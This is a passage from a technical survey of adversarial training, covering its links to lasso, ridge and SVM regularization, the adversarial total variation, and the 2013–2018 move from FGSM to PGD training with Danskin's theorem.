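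Gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually approaches the classifier with the largest margin even without an adversary, but it can be extremely slow. One example has a single training point, (1, 0) with label +1, and starting weights (0, c). The second input coordinate is zero, so ordinary training never changes the second weight. The first weight grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. With c = 10 and a step size of 1, ordinary training takes about 84,000 steps to reach a margin of 0.75. Adversarial training with ε = 0.75 also shrinks the second weight, and it reaches the same margin in nine steps.

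Charles and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to reach margin ε is at most polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). For a simple variant of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that updates only on mistakes, they bound the number of updates by ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))² for inputs of length at most 1. With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 121 updates, and it grows without limit as ε approaches γ. On the small Iris flower dataset, training reached a margin of ε quickly, but the margin grew only slowly after that.

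The gradient steps are essential to this speed. A trainer could instead collect adversarial examples and, after each round, pick any classifier that separates everything collected so far. Charles and colleagues construct a case where the resulting classifier may still have a tiny margin, and so little robustness to new attacks, after a number of rounds exponential in the input dimension.

### Regression and the division of the budget

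In linear regression the model predicts a number, and the usual loss is the squared residual, (y − w·x)². The adversary can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction and moves it away from the target, so the worst-case loss is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)² = (y − w·x)² + 2ε|y − w·x|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

With the weights (2, −1, 2), a residual of 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the loss rises from 0.36 to 1.1² = 1.21. The middle term is zero for a perfectly fitted example, but the last term remains, so the penalty never fades completely, unlike in classification.

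The result resembles the lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared residual and sets many weights to exactly zero. With an ℓ2 budget it resembles ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂². El Ghaoui and Lebret's robust least squares produces a similar penalty from a different adversary. Their adversary has one budget for the whole table of training inputs, with examples as rows and features as columns, and the sum of all squared changes may not exceed ρ². For changes to the inputs alone, *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) restates their result as

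max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ = ‖y − Xw‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₂

where X is the table, y now lists all the targets, and Δ is the table of changes. The adversary gains most by changing each row in proportion to its residual, and so spends nothing on rows that the model fits perfectly.

Giving each column of the table its own budget leads to the lasso. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) let the adversary change feature j across all examples by a vector of Euclidean length at most cⱼ. The resulting change in the predictions has length at most the sum of cⱼ|wⱼ|, and the adversary reaches this bound by pointing every column's change along the residuals. The worst-case residual length is therefore ‖y − Xw‖₂ plus that sum. With equal budgets this is the lasso, except that the residual length is not squared, which changes only the value of λ that gives the same solution. The theorem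 now appears in textbooks such as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

Xu and colleagues use this adversary to explain why the lasso drops features. A feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it remains useful under every allowed change to its column. Bertsimas and colleagues describe sparsity as a consequence of robustness.

Adversarial training gives each row its own budget, because the attacker changes each input separately. Two training examples show what difference this makes. With weights (2, −1, 2), residuals 3 and 4, and a budget of 0.1 in each case:

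| Who gets a budget of 0.1 | Worst-case residual length | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole table (robust least squares) | 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.30 | ‖w‖₂, exactly |
| Each column, ℓ2 norm (lasso) | 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.50 | ‖w‖₁, exactly |
| Each row, ℓ∞ norm (adversarial training) | √(3.5² + 4.5²) = 5.70 | None in general |

In the last row, the increase depends on how the residuals are spread. If they were 0 and 5, with the same total length, the worst case would be √(0.5² + 5.5²) = 5.52 instead of 5.70, so no fixed multiple of ‖w‖₁ gives both increases.

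Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out when the worst case equals a penalized loss and when a penalty only bounds it. For the row budgets of ℓ∞ adversarial training with n examples, the worst-case residual length lies between

‖y − Xw‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁ and ‖y − Xw‖₂ + √n ε‖w‖₁

The upper bound holds with equality when all the residuals have the same size, and the worst case approaches the lower bound when one residual dominates. With 10,000 examples the two penalties differ by a factor of 100, so the budget ε no longer determines the strength of the equivalent penalty. The equivalence is exact if the loss is the absolute residual instead of its square, because each example then contributes |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁ and the penalty can be taken out of the sum. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also show that where the equivalence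 fails, the robust and regularized problems may have no solution in common at any penalty strength.

### The support vector machine

The support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), plus a penalty on the norm of w. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) show that it also solves a robust problem that has no explicit penalty, in which an adversary has a single perturbation budget c to share among all the training examples. If some example is misclassified, the adversary can use the whole budget on it and raise the total loss by c‖w‖. Splitting the budget can't raise it further, because the slope of the hinge loss is never steeper than 1. The worst-case total is then the ordinary hinge loss plus c‖w‖, which is the support vector machine's objective.

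The equivalence holds only when no linear classifier separates the training data, because the argument requires every choice of weights to misclassify at least one example. Suppose the training set is a single example with a signed score of 2, and c‖w‖ is 1.5. The adversary can lower the score only to 0.5, which raises the hinge loss from 0 to 0.5, while the penalty would add 1.5. On separable data, the penalized objective is an upper bound on the worst case.

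Xu and colleagues consider it too conservative to give each of m examples its own budget c, because the total change can then reach mc. They cite experiments in which the ordinary penalty often did better than per-example robustness when the disturbances were noise. But an attacker who alters each input before the model sees it does have a separate budget for every input, so the equivalence doesn't show that a support vector machine withstands such an attacker.

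### Small budgets in linear regression

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the solutions of adversarial training with those of the lasso and ridge regression. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training and from the lasso were almost indistinguishable as the budget and λ varied. They prove that the two solutions match exactly when the targets are positive, each feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Every residual is then positive, and the average absolute residual equals the average target, which is constant. The term 2ε|y − w·x|‖w‖₁ therefore averages to a constant times ‖w‖₁, so the solution is a lasso solution for some λ.

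Adversarial training differs sharply from the lasso and ridge regression at small budgets when the model has more weights than training examples. Many choices of weights then interpolate the training data, meaning they fit it perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training picks the interpolating weights with the smallest dual norm exactly when ε is at or below a threshold that they calculate from the data. The lasso and ridge regression approach interpolation only as λ goes to zero.

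A single training example shows why. Let the input have Euclidean length 1 and the target be 1, and let a be the weight along the input. For a between 0 and 1, the square root of the worst-case loss is

(1 − a) + εa = 1 − (1 − ε)a

This is a straight line, so its minimum is at one end, which is a = 1 (a perfect fit) if ε is below 1 and a = 0 if ε is above 1. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which falls smoothly from 1 toward 0 as λ grows. In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of adversarial training likewise dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold.

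Below the threshold, increasing the budget does not change the model, which fits the noise in the data exactly. Such a model need not be fragile. In the simulations, the threshold relative to the typical size of an input generally rose with the number of features, and the interpolating model became more robust. This result depends on matching norms, though. Weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm can become more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks as features are added.

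A practical advantage of adversarial training over the lasso is that its budget can be set without knowing the noise in the targets. The lasso's error guarantee requires a λ proportional to that noise, which the analyst usually doesn't know. In the worst-case loss, the term 2ε|y − w·x|‖w‖₁ grows with the residuals, so the penalty adjusts to the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for adversarial training with a budget that depends only on the number of features and examples. On wheat genetics data, a budget chosen this way predicted a trait about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation. This budget shrinks as the number of examples grows, so it regularizes the model but doesn't protect it against an adversary whose ε stays fixed.

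Related work calculates the limits that clean and adversarial errors approach as problems grow. Ribeiro and colleagues cite such results by Javanmard and colleagues for linear regression and by Taheri and colleagues for classification, as well as work by Hassani and colleagues on linear models of random features.

### Kernels

A kernel method fits a linear model to features φ(x) that it computes from the input, often infinitely many of them. The model can be highly nonlinear in x and still linear in φ(x). Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, use this to extend the regression formula. If the adversary may change φ(x) by any amount of norm at most ε, the worst-case loss is

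(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the norm of the model's weights on the features. The exact inner solution lets them train by solving a series of weighted kernel ridge regressions. With a default budget that needs no estimate of the noise, the method often performed about as well as cross-validated kernel ridge regression.

An attacker changes x, not φ(x), and maximizing the loss over x is generally intractable because φ is nonlinear. Maximizing over changes to φ(x) instead gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for all input changes that move φ(x) by at most ε. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²), for example, a feature budget of 0.1 covers all input changes of Euclidean length up to about 0.07. The bound can be loose because most points near φ(x) don't correspond to any input.

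Xu and colleagues had found a similar limit for support vector machines. Gaussian-kernel features always make the training data separable, so the equivalence that holds for non-separable data becomes only an upper bound.

### The adversarial total variation

A regularization formula also exists without any linear model, provided that the loss counts errors and the classifier may be any function at all. Let u(x) be 1 where a classifier predicts label 1 and 0 where it predicts label 0. An input with label 0 is an ordinary error if u(x) = 1, and an error under attack if u equals 1 anywhere within ε of x. The two counts differ only for inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of inputs with the other prediction. The same holds for label 1, so

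adversarial risk = ordinary risk + share of inputs classified correctly but within ε of the boundary

where risk is the expected share of errors. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, write the last term as ε times a quantity called the adversarial total variation:

TV_ε(u) = (1/ε) E[ D(x, y) ]

Here D(x, y) is the largest increase in u from u(x) as the input moves within ε of x for label 0, and the largest decrease for label 1.

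For example, suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, label 1 has probability (1 + x)/2, and the classifier predicts label 1 when x is positive. The ordinary risk is 25%. With ε = 0.1, another 5.25% of inputs are classified correctly but lie within 0.1 of the boundary, so the adversarial risk is 30.25% and the total variation is 0.525. As ε shrinks, the total variation approaches 0.5, the density of the inputs at the boundary. In higher dimensions with smooth densities, the limit is the length or area of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data along it. For small ε, worst-case training therefore penalizes a boundary that is long or passes through dense regions of data.

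Scaling up the weights of a linear classifier lowers its worst-case logistic loss but doesn't make it more robust. The decision boundary doesn't move, so the error count under attack stays the same.

Earlier work showed that an optimal classifier exists and how to construct it from a convex problem in which u takes values between 0 and 1. Bungert and Schmitt add a dual form, which writes the total variation as a maximum over all rules that move each data point to a random place within its ε-ball. For a fixed rule, the expression being maximized is linear in u. In image denoising, a similar dual form of the classical total variation led to algorithms that provably converge. Bungert and Schmitt regard their result as a first step towards a rigorous treatment of the optimization in adversarial training.

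### Deep networks

One can apply the linear formula to a network by replacing w with the gradient of the network's score with respect to its input, but the result is exact only if that gradient is constant over the threat set. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 0.5) has slope 0 at x = 0, so the formula gives no change in output when x is perturbed. But an adversary with ε = 1 can raise the output to 0.5.

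Penalizing a network's weights can't replace worst-case training either. In a linear model, the norm of w measures how sensitive the score is at every input. In the two-weight model u·v·x, where u and v are now weights, doubling u and halving v can change |u| + |v| but leaves every prediction and every worst-case loss the same. A network's sensitivity also varies from input to input, so a single norm of its weights can't measure it everywhere.

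The total variation identity holds for any classifier, including a network's predictions. But evaluating its extra term requires determining, for each correctly classified input, whether an adversarial example exists within ε, which is the inner maximization problem. The convex problem behind the existence result doesn't apply to networks, because it searches over all functions u, whereas a network can represent only some of them and its parameterization is nonconvex.

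## Training experiments from 2013 to 2018: from added adversarial examples to the min-max objective

No formula gives the worst change to a deep network's input, so the first experiments searched for harmful changes numerically and trained on the results. They aimed mainly to lower the error on ordinary test data. By 2017 the aim had become resistance to attack, and researchers had learned that this resistance depended on how close the search came to the true maximum loss.

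### Adversarial examples as extra training data

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier assign it a chosen wrong label. This differs from the inner maximization, which maximizes the loss for a fixed size of change. The smallest change is hard to find exactly, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that estimates curvature from successive gradients, and tried different weights until the wrong label appeared.

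On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel were enough to make a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors. Randomly distorting the training images, which was already common practice, would therefore almost never produce adversarial examples.

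Szegedy et al. (2013) trained a network with adversarial data augmentation, which adds adversarial examples with their original labels to the training data. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training set. The network's test error was below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of about 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

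The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed each inner layer's output and trained the layers above it on the result. Examples for the higher layers seemed more useful than examples for the input. The improvement was a lower error on unaltered digits, which is weak evidence of resistance to attack. The method was also slow, because L-BFGS needs many gradient computations for each example. An example in the pool may also be out of date, because the network has changed since the example was generated.

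### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single formula. Close to an input x, a straight-line approximation to the loss is

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The right-hand side is linear in δ, so its maximizer over an ℓ∞ ball has the same form as for a linear model. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

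x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack needs only one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work because common network components, such as ReLU units, behave almost linearly by design. The attack shifts a linear score by ε‖w‖₁, which grows with the number of inputs. With an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the shift for a 32 × 32 colour image is about 9.6, although no input value changes by more than 0.031. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.17.

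On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the attack caused error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network averaged 97.6% confidence in its wrong answers. An ε of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

For training, they used a mixture of clean and adversarial loss:

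α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

with α = 0.5 throughout. The attack runs again at every training step. Error on clean test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the layers from 240 to 1,600 units and stopped training according to the error on adversarial validation examples, which was still changing after the clean validation error had levelled off. Five runs of this version averaged 0.78%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%.

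The same work included a control that tests whether the choice of the worst change matters. The maxout networks in this table differ in what they saw during training, and the last column is the error rate when FGSM attacks them with ε = 0.25:

| Training inputs | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|
| Clean digits only | 89.4% |
| Digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel | 86.2% |
| Digits with uniform random noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% |
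| Clean digits and FGSM examples, equally weighted | 17.9% |

The random changes gave almost no protection, although they all lie inside the same ball as the FGSM examples, so replacing the maximum with an average over the ball loses nearly all the benefit. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer's weights did no better. With a coefficient of only 0.0025, a hundredth of ε, the network's training error stayed above 5%, and smaller coefficients that allowed training to succeed brought no improvement.

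Goodfellow and colleagues generally preferred to perturb the input instead of the inner layers. When they perturbed units with unbounded outputs, the network learned to make those outputs so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. This lowered the training loss without making the network more robust. Later work found that networks trained on one-step input attacks could similarly lower their loss by making the attacks less effective.

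They also remarked that their procedure could be read as minimizing the worst-case error under an adversary's perturbations, though for a network this was only an interpretation. The 17.9% error was measured only against FGSM, and according to Mądry and colleagues, models trained this way remained completely vulnerable to slightly more sophisticated, iterative attacks.

### Three min-max formulations in 2015

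Three papers in 2015 formulated training as a worst-case problem. *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, by Ruitong Huang and colleagues, and *Understanding Adversarial Training*, by Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban, each gave a version of the min-max problem for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues cite both. The third paper was *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, by Lyu, Huang and Liang.

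All three groups used one-step attacks for the inner maximization. Shaham and colleagues explained that finding the exact worst change is intractable in general, and that even running an approximate search to completion at every training step would take too long. Lyu and colleagues added that the exact problem is difficult even for linear regression. The exact solution for linear models applies when the model predicts a single number. With several outputs, the adversary has to maximize the length of a vector of errors, a kind of inner problem that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had found intractable in general.

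Lyu and colleagues solved the linearized problem for a whole family of norms. With the straight-line approximation, the min-max problem becomes

min over θ of L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖*

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm, as in the linear case. Take a gradient of (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1. An ℓ∞ adversary changes the input by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which is FGSM, and raises the approximate loss by 0.1. An ℓ2 adversary moves along the gradient and raises it by 0.068. An ℓ1 adversary, whose budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, spends everything on the first number and raises it by 0.06. Lyu and colleagues preferred the ℓ2 version because the ℓ∞ penalty treats directions unequally and the ℓ1 penalty acts only on the largest entry of the gradient.

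They computed the changed input from the formula and minimized the loss there instead of minimizing the penalty directly, which takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. They reported the best accuracy on MNIST at the time without data augmentation, so they too judged the technique largely by its effect on clean data.

The algorithm in *Understanding Adversarial Training* alternates between one step that changes each input to increase the linearized loss and one step that updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on a mix of clean and adversarial loss, but this algorithm uses the clean inputs only to find the changed ones.

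To test it, Shaham and colleagues built a fixed collection of adversarial examples from images that an ordinarily trained network classified correctly. There were 1,203 for MNIST and 1,712 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then trained new networks with each of the three threat sets:

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, stored examples | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, stored examples |
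|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| ℓ1 changes | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| ℓ2 changes | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| ℓ∞ changes | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly in every case. Accuracy on the stored adversarial examples is weaker evidence of robustness, because the attack targeted the original network, not the new ones. Shaham and colleagues therefore also ran FGSM against each new network, and again found more resistance than in networks trained the ordinary way.

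But accuracy against FGSM was a poor measure of robustness at a large budget. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the paper reports 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a budget at which the adversary can turn every image the same grey. A classifier must give all those grey images the same label, so with ten classes its true accuracy under attack could be at most about 10%. The reported accuracy was about 60 percentage points higher because the attack was weak.

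### How one-step training fails

Suppose that the adversary may change a single pixel by up to 8 in either direction, and that the loss is 0.5 at the original value. As the pixel brightens, the loss rises steadily to 0.8 at a change of 3, then falls steadily to 0.3 at a change of 8. As the pixel darkens, the loss only falls. Because the loss rises at first as the pixel brightens, FGSM brightens it by the full 8, which leaves the loss lower than on the clean input. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means an error, so the model misclassifies the input at a change of 3 but seems safe when tested with FGSM.

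The first sign that something like this happened in real networks was that some models did better on FGSM examples than on clean images. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio called this effect label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, their 2016 study of adversarial training on ImageNet. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient and then moves every pixel by the same amount, so the resulting pattern carries information that a network can learn to use to predict the label. Kurakin and colleagues suggested computing the step without the true label, for example from the label the model considers least likely. Mądry and colleagues explained the effect more broadly, saying that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples and the network overfits to them.

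Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2017) described a related failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. If FGSM stands in for the maximum, the objective becomes

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y) ]

The parameters θ affect both the loss and the attack. Training can therefore lower the objective by making the network robust, or by changing the loss near the data so that the gradient at x no longer points towards a harmful change. The second outcome is a degenerate solution, in which the one-step attack becomes weak but the network stays vulnerable to better attacks. It can arise because each parameter update lowers the loss where the FGSM step lands, at a corner of the ball, without constraining the loss between x and that corner. With a true maximum this can't happen, because the objective is at least as large as the loss at every point in the ball.

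Experiments by Mądry and colleagues gave direct evidence that such a network's gradient misleads the attacker. They trained a wide network on FGSM examples of CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. It classified 95.1% of images correctly when FGSM used the network's own gradient, but only 53.7% when FGSM used the gradient of a separate, ordinarily trained network. An attacker normally does best with full knowledge of the target, so the network's own gradient must have been a poor guide to its weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, added examples computed on other, fixed networks, whose gradients don't change during training.

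Later measurements undermined FGSM's linearity assumption more generally. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that a line in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more region boundaries than a line in a random direction, so the networks were less linear in the direction where FGSM relies on linearity. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) argues that neither one-step gradient training nor a penalty on the input gradient can, in general, protect a network against iterative attacks.

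Whether one-step training fails depends on the budget ε. Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear within the ball that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as a stronger attack. In those cases, one-step training is a reasonable approximation to the min-max objective.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues kept the min-max objective and changed the method for its inner problem. Projected gradient descent (PGD), here used to climb the loss, works as follows for an ℓ∞ ball:

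1. Start from a random point in the ball around the clean input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every input number by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If any number is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and train on the final point.

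In one line, with Π for the projection, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

In the one-pixel example, if PGD starts at a random change of −4 and takes seven steps of size 2, it first passes through −2, 0, 2 and 4. The slope then reverses, so PGD moves back to 2, returns to 4, and ends at 2. The loss there is 0.7, which is below the true maximum of 0.8 but high enough to reveal the error that FGSM missed. Because PGD computes a new gradient after every small step, it doesn't depend on the loss being linear across the whole ball.

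Iterated versions of FGSM already existed, and Mądry and colleagues cited Kurakin's work for them. They added the claim that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients, based partly on finding that many random restarts ended at similar losses. They used Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum, to justify updating the parameters with the gradient at the attacked input.

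Madry et al. (2018) used ε = 0.3 and 40 attack steps of 0.01 for MNIST, and ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and 7 steps of 2 for CIFAR-10. These attacks can't always cross the whole ball. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the ball is 0.6 wide, and seven steps of 2 cover at most 14 of 16. During training, they ran only one attack per image in each pass through the data, because every pass gives each image a new random start.

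PGD training takes a lot of computation. An ordinary training step needs one gradient computation per image, FGSM training needs two, training with seven-step PGD needs eight, and training with 40-step PGD needs 41.

On MNIST, an ordinarily trained network with two convolutional layers had an accuracy of 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. After PGD training, the same architecture reached 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under 40-step PGD. The strongest attack tested, with 100 steps and 20 random starts, lowered accuracy to 89.3%.

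Part of this success depends on the dataset. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of those 3 had a single nonzero weight. Each filter multiplied a pixel by a constant, subtracted a threshold and set negative results to zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. This suits digits made of nearly black and nearly white pixels, but would suit photographs much less. Copying these features into a network by hand didn't make it robust, since PGD still fooled it on every test image. Later attacks showed that the original network was much less resistant to ℓ2 changes than tests with PGD had suggested.

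### The comparison on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments compare three ways of training on two sizes of network, with ε = 8 for all the attacks. The wide network has ten times as many filters per layer as the simple one in its main layers. The last column gives the final training loss, measured on the kind of input that the network trained on:

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Training loss |
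|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Simple | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Simple | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Both FGSM-trained networks show label leaking, meaning they are more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. Both fail completely against PGD, doing slightly worse than networks with no adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues' variant of FGSM, which starts with a small random change, didn't expose this weakness either, since the wide network still scored 95.0% against it.

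A low value of the min-max objective means little if the attack used in training is weak. The wide FGSM-trained network reached a training loss of 0.0056, about a quarter of the PGD-trained network's 0.0218, but its true worst-case loss was far higher, because for every test image some allowed change caused an error.

PGD-trained networks also lose accuracy when the attack is stronger than the one used in training. The wide network's accuracy fell from 50.0% under the 7-step training attack to 45.8% under 20 steps. Seven steps therefore did not reach the maximum, but the drop was much smaller than the 95 percentage points the one-step network lost in the equivalent test. PGD with a different loss function, based on the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect labels, reduced accuracy to 46.8%. The network kept 86.0% accuracy on PGD examples computed on an ordinarily trained copy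 and 64.2% on examples from an independent PGD-trained copy.

### Network capacity

Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need larger networks. A simple boundary may be enough to separate a set of points, but keeping a ball around each point on the correct side requires a more complicated one. They tested this on MNIST by starting with a small network, with 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and 64 units in the next layer, and repeatedly doubling its size.

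The smallest networks classified clean digits well after ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every digit the same label. Larger networks had lower training loss under PGD. With ordinary training on clean digits, larger networks were also more resistant to one-step attacks, particularly for small ε.

On CIFAR-10, widening the network reduced the training loss under PGD from 1.11 to 0.0218. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so the wide network can have misclassified at most about 3% of its training images under the training attack. The same attack caused errors on half of the test images. The simple network was too small to fit the attacked training data, but widening it raised test accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

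Clean accuracy rose much more, from 79.4% to 87.3%. Under the 20-step attack, the simple PGD-trained network kept about 55% of the correct classifications it made without an attack, and the wide one kept about 52%. Greater width mainly helped the network classify new images correctly and did not make those classifications harder to change.

Kurakin and colleagues had also found that capacity matters for adversarial training on ImageNet. But training against multi-step attacks didn't make their models resistant to such attacks, whereas it did for Mądry and colleagues. The two studies used different datasets and networks, so the comparison alone doesn't show why their results differed.

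### Where the gain came from

The two wide networks trained on FGSM and on PGD examples had the same objective, architecture and budget, and differed only in the attack used to approximate the inner maximum. Under 20-step PGD, the FGSM-trained network had a robust accuracy of 0.0% and the PGD-trained network 45.8%. Writing the problem as a min-max objective, as the 2015 papers had already done, therefore gave no protection by itself at this budget. The formula was useful because it implies that a training attack should be judged by how high a loss it finds. The older view of adversarial examples as extra data gives no reason to consider FGSM examples inadequate, since they are varied, quick to compute and lower the test error.

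Dropping the clean half of the mixed loss probably doesn't explain the difference. If the average of the clean and worst-case losses is v, the worst-case loss is at most 2v, so a small mixed loss would also guarantee robustness, provided that the attack finds the true maximum. But Mądry and colleagues did not train on a mixture of clean and PGD examples, so their results don't show how the mixture would compare in practice.

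Moving from FGSM to PGD also changed the number of steps, their size, the random start and the amount of computation all at once. Later work separated some of these changes. In 2020 Wong and colleagues trained with a single gradient step from a random starting point in the ball. *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) lists 46.8% robust accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Wong's method, compared with 47.4% and 87.3% for that of Mądry and colleagues. Many steps are therefore not essential at this perturbation size.

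Training with only a few attack steps can still fail, though. *Make Some Noise* (2022), a study of how to make one-step training reliable, reports results for a wide network trained on CIFAR-10 with two-step PGD. Its robust accuracy was 81.5% at the smallest perturbation budget, varied greatly between runs at the second largest, and was 0.0% at the largest. Extra steps help because they keep the attack close to the maximum loss as the network changes, which is harder with a larger budget.

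Adversarial training improved clean accuracy in the early experiments, but PGD training reduced it, from 95.2% to 87.3% for the wide network on CIFAR-10. The difference in attacks matters here too, because PGD examples are much harder to fit than the one-step examples of 2015. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the threat set and how much from the limits of the network or the training data. Widening the network recovered about eight of the points that the simple network had lost, so limited capacity caused at least part of the loss.

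## Danskin's theorem and the gradient of the worst-case loss

PGD training attacks each input, then updates the parameters as if the attacked input were an ordinary training example. This treats the attack as fixed, although the worst change to an input depends on the parameters. Mądry and colleagues defended this shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivatives of a maximum that John Danskin published in 1966. The theorem justifies the shortcut for an input with a single worst change, but for inputs with several, Mądry and colleagues relied on a false corollary. Real training also departs from the theorem's conditions because it uses ReLU units and imperfect attacks.

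### Why the change can stay fixed

For a single input x with label y, write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). The worst-case loss is then

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ)

Suppose the maximizer δ* is unique and moves smoothly as θ changes. By the chain rule, the gradient of φ is the sum of the effect of θ on the loss with δ* held fixed and the effect of θ through the movement of δ*. The second term is zero. If δ* lies inside the threat set, the loss has zero gradient with respect to δ there, so moving δ* slightly has no first-order effect. If δ* moves along the edge of the set, the derivative of the loss along that path must also be zero, because otherwise a neighbouring point on the edge would give a higher loss.

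For example, let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. For θ in the same range, the maximizer is δ = θ, so the maximum is φ(θ) = θ²/2, which has slope θ. Differentiating g with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which also equals θ at the maximizer.

The linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 2) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 gives the same agreement. Its worst-case score is w·x − ε‖w‖₁, and the gradient of this score in w is x − ε sign(w) = (0.2, −0.1, 0). This is the attacked input x + δ, which is also the gradient of w·(x + δ) in w when δ is held fixed.

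### The theorem and its proof

The lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) give the conditions for Danskin's theorem. The threat set S must be compact, which for a set of vectors in ℝⁿ means closed and bounded. The function g must be jointly continuous in θ and δ and differentiable in θ for every δ, and its gradient ∇θ g must also be jointly continuous in θ and δ. The theorem doesn't assume that the maximizer is unique or varies smoothly with θ.

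The conclusion concerns the directional derivative φ′(θ; h), which is the rate at which φ changes as θ starts to move in direction h. It is one-sided, so the rate along −h need not be the opposite of the rate along h. Under the conditions above, this derivative exists for every h and

φ′(θ; h) = max over maximizers δ* of h·∇θ g(θ, δ*)

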